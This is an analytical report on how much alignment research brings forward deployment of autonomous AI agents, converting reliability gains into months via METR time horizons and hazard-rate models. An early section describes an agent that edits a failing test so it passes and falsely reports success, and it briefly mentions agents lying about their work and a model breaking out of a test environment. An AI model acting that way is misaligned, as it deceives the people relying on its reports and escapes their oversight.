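# How much does progress in AI alignment bring forward the deployment of autonomous agents?

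## What is being estimated, and in what units?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their users and developers intend. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal. People give more work to agents they can rely on, so alignment research may bring forward the date when agents do a great deal with little supervision. Some who worry about the dangers of advanced AI see this as a drawback of the research, because an earlier date leaves less time to prepare. Others think the effect is small, or welcome it. Much of the disagreement is about the size of the effect, in weeks, months or years, and no one has measured all of it.

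Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving, checking or correcting it. A coding agent that asks permission before every command has very little autonomy, while one that writes a change, tests it and releases it to customers without anyone reviewing it has a lot. Reliability is the probability that an agent succeeds, either at a whole task or at one step. Per-step reliability is the probability that it completes a step without a fatal error.

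### Failures of capability and failures of alignment

Capability is what a system can do when it is trying to do the task as intended. Alignment progress is improvement in whether it does what its users and developers intend, which includes reporting honestly on its own work. People also use "capability" loosely to mean whatever a user can get a system to do, and in that sense alignment progress raises capability by definition. The narrower definition separates the two, at least in principle.

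Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that makes an automated test fail. If the agent tries several repairs and reports that none worked, that is a failure of capability. If it instead edits the test so that it passes with the bug still in place, and reports success, that is a failure of alignment. This is a typical case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task. The false report does as much damage as the edit, since the programmer now has no reason to check the code.

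Suppose an agent gives up after ten minutes on a bug it could have fixed in thirty. If it could not tell how close it was, the problem is a gap in capability. If its training rewarded short, plausible attempts, the problem is alignment. Cases like this are common. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, classified 31 failed runs by a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures and only 2 of o1's, which is a clear gain in capability. Abandoning the task too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's. These counts do not show that o1 quit more readily, because it was failing at harder tasks. But one analyst could attribute those 16 failures, half of the o1 sample, to capability and another could attribute them to alignment, so the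 credit that alignment work gets for later improvement depends on who classifies the failures.

The best-known alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. This makes the original model better at following instructions but can train it to give wrong answers that raters like.

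### A difference between two dates

The acceleration effect is how much earlier a given level of autonomous deployment arrives because of alignment progress. To calculate it one has to fix the level first. Say it is the point at which half of large software firms let agents release code that no person has read. Then:

acceleration effect = date without the alignment work − date with the alignment work

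As a hypothetical example, if firms reach a given level of deployment in March 2028 but would have reached it in June 2028 without progress in alignment, the effect is three months. A negative effect means that alignment progress delayed deployment. The effect can differ between levels. Better alignment might have little effect on when people let agents draft emails but a large effect on when they let agents move money.

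Only one of the two dates can be observed. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the other, which is when deployment would have happened without the alignment work in question. Suppose one laboratory publishes a training method that halves reward hacking, and a rival would have published the same method a month later. Without the first laboratory's paper, the world a month later would have everything the actual world had when the paper came out, plus whatever else people invented in the meantime. Deployment would therefore happen at most a month later, though a fixed deadline could make the delay longer, for instance if a funding round closed during that month. The effect may well be less than a month, because deployment may be waiting for something else, such as cheaper computing or a change in insurance terms. In that case, having the method earlier doesn't change the deployment date.

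The size of the effect also depends on how much research the counterfactual removes. Removing the whole field gives a larger number than removing a single paper, but the counterfactual is less clear. Companies that sell agents lose customers when the agents cheat, so without the field they would still have assigned engineers to the problem under another name, and nobody knows quite how well those engineers would have done. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about "the effect of alignment research" by a factor of ten, because one means a single paper and the other means the whole field.

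The estimate also depends on whether the work produces a one-off shift or a lasting change in the rate of progress. A one-off shift moves every later date forward by the same amount, while a faster rate moves distant dates forward more than near ones. In a toy calculation where a piece of work makes all later progress 10% faster, a level of deployment 12 months away arrives about 1.1 months early, and one 36 months away arrives about 3.3 months early.

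The rate of AI progress does change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Neither figure isolates the effect of alignment, but AI's role in the acceleration suggests that this effect could grow over time. If agents become more trustworthy and developers therefore let them do more AI research, that would speed up later progress too.

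### How alignment work could move the date

Alignment progress brings deployment forward most directly by letting agents finish longer tasks. An agent that stops faking test results, or stops straying into work nobody asked for, completes more jobs even if its underlying skill has not changed.

Users may also trust agents with more work, even if the agents get no better at finishing tasks. A person who has caught an agent lying about its work checks everything it does afterwards, and the checking can take as much time as the agent saved. If agents report their work honestly, users can reasonably check less.

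Developers may pause less often if their models behave better. A company that finds its model breaking out of a test environment may halt training or hold back a release, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026.

Another route is investment. Products that behave well sell, and sales attract investment that pays for the chips and researchers needed to produce the next model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, is the usual example, though people still disagree about how far it brought later progress forward. Of the four routes, investment is the most likely to change the rate of progress and the hardest to trace back to any particular piece of alignment work.

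Alignment research can also delay deployment. With a better test for deception, a developer may find that its model is deceptive and have to hold the release until the problem is fixed. Without the test, the company would have released the model on schedule, unaware of the problem. The same project can easily delay this year's release by some weeks and make next year's model easier to deploy, so the sign of its effect may depend on when it is measured.

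Estimating each route separately and adding up the results would count some of the same months several times, because one improvement can act through several routes. An agent that cheats less, for example, finishes more tasks, earns more trust and attracts more investment.

### The time horizon

The route through longer tasks is the easiest to express in months, because METR has published a measure of task length since 2025. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays software engineers, machine learning specialists and cybersecurity specialists to attempt a set of tasks and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It runs each agent six times on each task. It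 then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. In the form that Kwa and colleagues give it, the curve is:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the probability of success is one half.

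A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon can't necessarily do any two hours of a professional's work, because the tasks are self-contained and have checkable answers, and the people whose times define the tasks' length start without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer.

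GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on each task. This matters for deployment because a user who knew which jobs the agent reliably completes could hand those over without supervision. An agent that reported honestly on its own work would help the user identify them.

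Few people will delegate a job to an agent that fails half the time, so the horizon at higher success rates matters as well. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. As an illustration, if the ratio is five, a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a full working week, corresponds to an 80% horizon of 8 hours, and extending the same curve to 99% gives about 12 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones, but it expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trend at 50%.

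*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, says the best recent models can complete tasks that take a skilled person about a full working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about an hour.

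The doubling time, meaning how long the horizon of the best agents takes to double, is what turns a gain in task length into calendar time:

months gained = doubling time × log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)

If alignment work makes agents' horizons 25% longer, the work has gained about a month, since horizons would have grown that much anyway in a little over a month at the current pace. The table applies this toy conversion to several gains in horizon length, using both the current doubling time and the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported. It treats each gain as a one-off shift.

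| Gain in time horizon | Months gained, doubling every 3.6 months | Months gained, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 25% longer | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 50% longer | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Twice as long | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Four times as long | 7.2 | 14.0 |

A given improvement is worth fewer months when the trend is faster, so the choice of doubling time matters. After enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old task set had given 165 days since 2023, so the estimate also depends on which tasks are used.

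METR's doubling time is more reliable than its time horizons, at least for the conversion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the spread between people. The estimates are weakest for long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update uses harder tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human times are estimates.

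The conversion also assumes that every doubling is an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range the relation is close to a straight line, so the assumption looks safer for agents in late 2026 than for those in 2024.

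The time horizon reflects alignment as well as capability. METR checks runs for reward hacking and re-scores them where its reviewers see fit, presumably as failures, so if two agents are equally skilled, the one that cheats less should get the longer horizon. The trend in horizons therefore already includes some alignment progress.

The other is that ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those in the companies' data. Naam derived the extrapolations from a separate benchmark index, so the exact ratios are somewhat doubtful. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that holds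 up, the doubling time that matters for deployment is longer than 3.6 months, and the same gain in task length corresponds to more months than the middle column of the table shows.

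## How much does a small gain in reliability lengthen the tasks an agent can finish?

We can use the time horizon to convert a gain in task length into months, but most improvements to agents come as fewer mistakes. After a change in training, for example, an agent might misread instructions slightly less often, or less often claim to have run a test it skipped. To convert such an improvement into months, we first need to know how much longer a task the agent can now finish. On the simplest model of how errors add up, a change too small to notice on a single step can double that length.

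### Tasks as chains of steps

Suppose a task consists of n steps and the agent has to get through all of them. At each step it makes a fatal error with probability e, where a fatal error is one that it never repairs and that ruins the task. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that getting through one makes the next no easier and no harder. The agent gets through the first step with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and all n with probability:

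P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The 50% horizon, counted in steps, is the n that makes this one half. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − e). Since ln 0.5 is about −0.69, and ln(1 − e) is very close to −e when e is small:

50% horizon ≈ 0.69 ÷ e steps

| Per-step reliability | 50% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of finishing a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 2 steps | 61% |
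| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps | 90% |

Raising an agent's per-step reliability from 99% to 99.5% doubles its horizon, because it halves the errors. The same half-point gain at 90% lengthens the horizon by less than 6%, from 6.6 steps to 6.9. The effect depends on the share of fatal errors that an improvement removes. If it removes a fraction r, every horizon becomes 1 ÷ (1 − r) times as long. Cutting errors by 10% lengthens the horizon by 11%, cutting them by 25% lengthens it by a third, and cutting them by 50% doubles it.

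The fraction r is the reduction in all fatal errors together. If a training method halves one kind of mistake, and that kind causes a fifth of the agent's failures, then r is 10%, not 50%. Using a result such as "halves reward hacking" in the formula therefore requires knowing what share of the failures reward hacking caused before the change.

Mistakes that the agent catches and repairs don't count towards e. An agent that slips on 2% of its steps and repairs half the slips has a fatal error rate of 1%. If it learns to repair three quarters of them, the rate falls to 0.5% and the horizon doubles, though the agent slips as often as before. Kwa and colleagues thought the main drivers of the growth in horizons were greater reliability, a better ability to adapt to mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use.

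The model applies only to tasks whose parts depend on each other. An agent that fails ten of a thousand separate maths problems has still solved 990. Similarly, METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

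The same gain in reliability raises the success rate more on some jobs than on others. Halving the error rate raises a success rate of 25% to 50%, the largest possible increase in percentage points. A success rate of 99% rises to 99.5%, and one of 1% rises to 10%. Someone who assigns only short, safe jobs may not notice the improvement, even though the agent fails half as often.

Many jobs need a success rate close to 99%, and under this model an agent can reach that rate only on much shorter tasks. The 99% horizon is ln 0.99 ÷ ln(1 − e) steps, which is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon for any e. An agent with a 50% horizon of 693 steps therefore has a 99% horizon of only 10 steps. The ratio is 69 because an agent that succeeds at each job 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 jobs in a row.

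### Ord's half-life

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so the model needs another unit of length before anyone can test it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the minutes that a person would need for the task, and proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, this is a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. Radioactive atoms have a constant hazard rate, which is why physicists can describe them with a half-life, and on Ord's proposal the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If the half-life is h, the chance of finishing a task of length t is:

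P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

This is the independent-step model with human minutes in place of steps. An hour's work has the same chance of success whether one treats it as a single job or as six ten-minute jobs in a row, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to finish a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

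Ord relied entirely on METR's original set of 170 tasks and its published plots of how six agents' success rates fell as the tasks got longer. Ord drew an exponential curve for each agent over METR's own curves. The exponential fitted some agents better than METR's curve and others worse, and Ord judged the fit about equal overall. Ord considered the exponential more plausible before looking at the data because it has one adjustable number per agent where METR's curve has two. Ord made no formal statistical comparison and called the result merely suggestive. That seems right, since curves of both shapes pass close to a handful of noisy bars. Ord also left open whether the pattern holds outside METR's tasks.

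If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model and the best in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, where a constant hazard rate implies about three times. A gap that is consistently in the same direction is harder to attribute to noise, although the models all attempted the same tasks, so their errors may be related. By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

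The choice of curve matters a lot at high reliability. With a constant hazard rate, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, compared with about 12 minutes on METR's curve. The half-life is probably better for estimating the effect of a change in the error rate than for judging which jobs an agent can do almost without fail.

Ord also tentatively concluded that, if a constant hazard rate explains the data, long tasks likely fail because they contain many subtasks in sequence and the agent has to succeed at every one. This would also mean that agents in early 2025 were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would have left them at about 6% on tasks of 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. This may be because people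 go back and repair their mistakes. Ord also offered another explanation, that the human data mix people of different ability. The more able people account for most of the successes on long tasks, which flattens the combined curve even if each person has a constant hazard rate.

### From errors to months

The step from errors to dates needs only the doubling time, D, which METR most recently put at about 3.6 months. If an improvement removes a fraction r of fatal errors, the horizon grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − r), and the trend would have taken this long to deliver the same growth:

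months gained = D × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − r))

The table is an illustrative calculation, because nobody has cut an agent's error rate by a quarter and then observed how much sooner companies deployed it. The first column of months is based on the assumption that progress speeds up further, and the last uses METR's original doubling time.

| Cut in fatal errors | Horizon grows by | Months gained, doubling every 2 months | Months gained, doubling every 3.6 months | Months gained, doubling every 7 months |
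|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 33% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 100% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 900% | 6.6 | 12.0 | 23.3 |

A given cut in the error rate saves less time when the trend is faster, because errors would have fallen quickly anyway. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the error rate falls by about 17% a month with no special effort, so a one-off cut of 10% saves a little over two weeks. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the error rate falls by only about 9% a month, and the same cut saves slightly more than a month.

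The gain in months also shrinks if progress speeds up after the improvement. A 25% cut is worth about 0.4 of a doubling, so it brings a level of deployment forward by about 0.4 of the doubling time when agents reach that level. An improvement made in 2026 could therefore be worth a month and a half for a level that agents reach in 2027, but less than a month for one they reach later, if doublings have become quicker by then.

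A job that demands higher reliability becomes feasible later, but a given cut in errors brings it forward by the same number of months. Ord calculated that, with a seven-month doubling time, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the delay is about 22 months. Suppose a company wants 99% success on two-hour jobs. With a constant hazard rate, that takes a 50% horizon of about 138 hours. A 50% horizon that starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months reaches that length in 6.4 months. If errors are first cut by 25%, it takes 4.9 months. The saving is a month and a half, the same as for a company that would accept 50% success.

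The formula uses only the ratio between two horizons, so an error that inflates every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the result, but mixing horizons from different analyses does. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Comparing an old model without that adjustment to a new one with it would show a false gain of one to two months.

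### What the conversion takes for granted

The table assumes a constant hazard rate, and its results depend on that assumption. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, dividing it by some factor at every point lengthens the horizons by more than that factor, because the extra minutes that a more reliable agent reaches are also its safest. If the hazard rises, the horizons grow by less than that factor. In the web version of the paper, Ord mistakenly claims that every horizon grows by that factor whatever the shape of the hazard curve.

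The size of the correction follows from a formula that Zhao (2026) derived in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* to compare the chance that one run succeeds with the chance that two runs both do. Zhao supposes that the total hazard over a task grows as the task's length to the power k, so k is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, below 1 if it falls during the task, and above 1 if it rises. Dividing the hazard by some factor then multiplies the horizon by that factor to the power 1/k, so the months in the table have to be divided by k. Ord's later essay puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents, which turns the 1.5 months for a 25% cut in hazard into 2.5. Zhao's estimates for recent models are around 2, which turns it into 0.75, but they rest on assumptions that the data cannot verify. The value of the same improvement therefore varies by a factor of more than three depending on k, which researchers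 have yet to settle.

The conversion also assumes that the trend continues at a known pace. In January 2026, after horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The best measured model at that point had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours, and by November METR's figure for the best models had passed 24. At the pace Cotra started from, a 25% cut in errors was worth about two and a half months of progress. By November the same cut was worth one and a half months, because horizons were growing faster.

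Progress also comes in jumps, because companies release models a few months apart. Suppose, as a simplified example, that releases come every two and a half months and a 10% cut in errors applies to all of them. About one time in five, the cut gets agents to a given level one release earlier, saving two and a half months. Otherwise it makes no difference. The average saving is still the 0.55 months in the table, but a developer who looked at one such improvement would most likely see no effect on the date.

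Another assumption is that the gain adds to the trend. The trend is itself made up of reductions in errors, so a new reduction adds to it only if the next model would not have brought the same one. If researchers stop an agent from misreading a certain kind of instruction six weeks before a larger model would have read it correctly, the fix does not bring forward anything companies deploy after those six weeks. The researchers could also have worked on something else. If their project cuts errors by 10% when another would have cut them by 15%, the net effect is a small delay.

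Lastly, the table treats a longer horizon as if it were deployment. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures on real research work, where OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. If three hours is typical, Ord's formula gives a half-life of about 2.7 hours, far below the horizons on METR's benchmark. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models). OpenAI could hand over most of the checks now, so a 25% cut in errors would not bring their deployment forward. For the inference work, the same cut would raise the success rate from 25% to about 35% under the formula, and few managers would stop reviewing code because of that.

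## Do agents' errors really compound at a steady rate?

A reduction in errors is easiest to convert into months of earlier deployment if an agent is as likely to fail in the tenth hour of a task as in the first. The evidence on this seems to conflict. When researchers compare success rates on tasks of different lengths, an agent's chance of failing in the next hour appears to fall as a task goes on. When they follow single runs step by step, agents appear to do worse the longer they work. How far a given improvement brings deployment forward depends on which pattern is right.

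### Comparing tasks of different lengths

In January, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a common choice in survival analysis when the risk of failure changes over time:

P(success) = exp(−(t ÷ L)^k)

Here t is the length of the task in human time and L sets the scale. The hazard falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. At k = 1 the curve is Ord's half-life model. If k is 0.6, the hazard an hour into a task is about 40% of the hazard six minutes in.

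Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For the people who had attempted METR's tasks, k was about 0.37. Hamilton suggests that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while AI agents keep failing at random at a higher rate throughout. The table shows a toy calculation for three workers who each have a 50% horizon of one hour.

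| Shape of the hazard | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 2-hour task | 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant) | 93% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| k = 0.6 (typical agent) | 84% | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 41% | 20% |

A lower k helps on long tasks and hurts on short ones, so it isn't better or worse in itself.

Hamilton wanted to know whether larger AI models become more resistant to errors over long tasks. On this evidence they don't, since k shows no relation to model size. Larger models have a lower hazard throughout a task, but it falls no faster than it does for smaller models. The question came from a comparison with cancer in animals. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways to suppress errors.

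The Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's own, with each fitting better for seven models. In March, METR (2026) made a similar comparison by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the missing results. The Weibull did about as well as most versions of METR's curve. The best predictions came from a version that gave every model the same slope, which agrees with Hamilton's finding that the shape hardly varies between models.

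METR also showed how much the shape can depend on a few easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its record was strictly better, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. Such failures would also lower k in a Weibull fit, as would errors in the human times. METR estimates that one in five individual timings is wrong by a factor of more than about three.

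Ord accepted Hamilton's result in February because k was significantly below 1 for every model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a feature of METR's tasks could lower k for all the models at once. Ord did not treat the two-parameter curve's better fit as decisive, since such a curve always fits at least as well as a special case of it with one parameter.

Ord was more worried about the 99% horizon, which the Weibull curve puts at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes, and the Weibull would give about 35 seconds. The gap depends on the fitted slopes, and setting k to 0.6 gives about two minutes. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, but thinks the main lesson is that nobody knows the 99% horizon. This uncertainty greatly affects forecasts. Going from a 50% horizon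 of 40 hours to 99% success on two-hour jobs takes 6.4 months under a constant hazard, but about 21 months if k is 0.6.

### Following single runs

A falling hazard would mean that agents settle into a task. Researchers who watch agents work step by step mostly report the opposite.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on four kinds of synthetic task in which a program could check every answer. In one, the agent tracks account balances through a series of transactions. In another, it follows a hidden chain of links, seeing each link only after inspecting the one before. Across 10,664 runs, a constant error rate gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. On the hidden chains the decline was abrupt. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, finished every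 chain of two or four links and 87% of chains of eight. At a constant error rate it would have finished about 76% of chains of sixteen, but it finished 13%. The percentages for this task are all multiples of a fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs.

The drop from 0.58 to 0.44 does not show that the hazard rises, because the hazard counts only runs that have not yet failed, while Mittal's average includes the steps after a mistake. An agent that gets a balance wrong at step 5 will probably get later balances wrong too, so accuracy falls through the run even if the chance of a first mistake never changes. Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered from an error, which suggests that carried-over mistakes cause much of the drop. The models were also old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024.

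Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, separated first mistakes from later ones and studied more realistic tasks. They collected 2,518 runs by models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on software repair, work in a computer terminal, and bioinformatics. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and the researchers also had a label for every step in the software and terminal runs. In software repair, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

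Mistakes therefore tend to cluster, and whether the agent recovers from the first one matters most. In 69.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent never solved the task. In 38.5%, it never acknowledged the mistake. When agents did notice, it was usually because of an error message, and they caught the mistake unprompted only about one time in seven. In about 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct, so a user who read only the end of the run would have seen no sign of trouble.

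Recovery depended heavily on the kind of work. Software agents solved the task after a mistake 72% of the time, and terminal agents 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback, since a failing test reveals a bad repair whether or not the agent suspects it. Noticing the mistake made almost no difference. Software agents recovered 76% of the time either way, and terminal agents recovered 18% of the time if they noticed and 16% if they didn't. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, similarly reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside feedback.

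Better recovery from mistakes could lengthen horizons considerably. In a toy calculation with a constant hazard, if terminal agents recovered as often as software agents, the share of their mistakes that prove fatal would fall from 81% to 28% and their horizon would nearly triple. At a 3.6-month doubling time, that is equivalent to about five and a half months of progress. Much of the gain might come from better tests, which a company could adopt without waiting for a new model.

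Rahman and colleagues conclude that long runs fail because an early mistake goes uncaught, not because agents make more mistakes on long tasks. Their data only partly support this. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and seem to have gone wrong gradually. The first mistake also wasn't always early. In the failed software runs, the median first mistake came at step 14 and the median run lasted 23 steps. In terminal runs, the median first mistake came at step 7 and the median run lasted 24 steps.

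In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) also argue that errors are correlated, which makes long tasks fail more often than a constant error rate would predict. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, three times each with two agent designs, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the simpler design, average success was 76% on tasks that take people up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on longer ones. For some models, success fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen3 30B solved 76% of the shortest tasks. Assuming that tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours have four times as many steps, a constant error rate would give 33% success on them, but the model solved 22%.

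Correlated errors can't explain a shortfall of this kind by themselves. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong 10% of the time. The agent gets through both steps 81% of the time if the errors are independent, and 90% of the time if they always happen together. If the same number of errors fall in fewer runs, more runs have no errors, so an appendix in which Khanal and colleagues derive the opposite must be wrong. Their other evidence is that more runs fail at the start when the task is long. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first part rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. This suggests that the long tasks were harder from the outset, not that errors accumulated within a run.

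Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this confusion in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* by lengthening the tasks themselves. They inserted steps that no agent could skip, or joined several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success held steady or declined slowly before dropping sharply. The drop came after small extensions on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks. A constant hazard would not produce such a sharp drop, so the results suggest that the hazard rises with task length.

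One possible reason is that agents fail in different ways on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues report that planning errors and forgotten instructions come to dominate. In one example, a shopping agent filters for new items only, then puts a refurbished one in the cart after a long stretch of browsing. Their evidence for this shift is weaker than their evidence for the drop in success. Their main chart breaks down failure types by domain, not task length, and they checked the AI judge that assigned the types against a human annotator on only 40 runs.

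### Why both results can be true

METR compares different tasks rather than the same task at different lengths. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the average hazard falls with length even when the hazard on each task is constant.

Suppose, for example, that at every length half of the tasks are easy for the agent and half are hard. The agent has a 5% chance of failing in any hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in any hour of a hard one. Average success on one-hour tasks is then 72.5%. If the average hazard were constant, success on five-hour tasks would be 20%, but it is 40%, because the agent still solves most of the easy tasks while failing almost all of the hard ones. A Weibull curve fitted to these averages would have k below 1, although the agent's hourly chance of failure on each task never changes.

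Mittal's projections probably show the same effect. Mittal projects success of 42% at 8 steps, 30% at 30 steps and 24% at 100 steps, and attributes these figures to a constant reliability of 0.61 per step. But a constant 0.61 per step would give only about 2% success at 8 steps. The projections look more like an average over many models and tasks, in which the weak combinations fail almost immediately and the strong ones keep succeeding.

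The hazard also appears to fall in Khanal and colleagues' results if one measures task length by how long a person would take. Even if their shortest tasks all took the full five minutes, a constant hazard per minute would predict 0.2% success on two-hour tasks, but they observed 52% on tasks at least that long. But human time is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25.

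Zhao proved that if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards or from tasks whose hazards rise, so we can learn little from it about single tasks. Kwa and colleagues' results meet this condition, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. In a simulation in which every task had a constant hazard, Zhao's Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, below Hamilton's range for the best models. The differences between tasks also seem to be large. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) allowed tasks of the same human length to vary in difficulty, which changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

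Repeated attempts at the same task can separate difficulty from luck. In METR's data, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent, a figure Zhao takes from Fithian's analysis. Agents therefore tend to solve a task every time or never, which means tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the average curve, so the curve for a single task must be steeper, which means a higher k.

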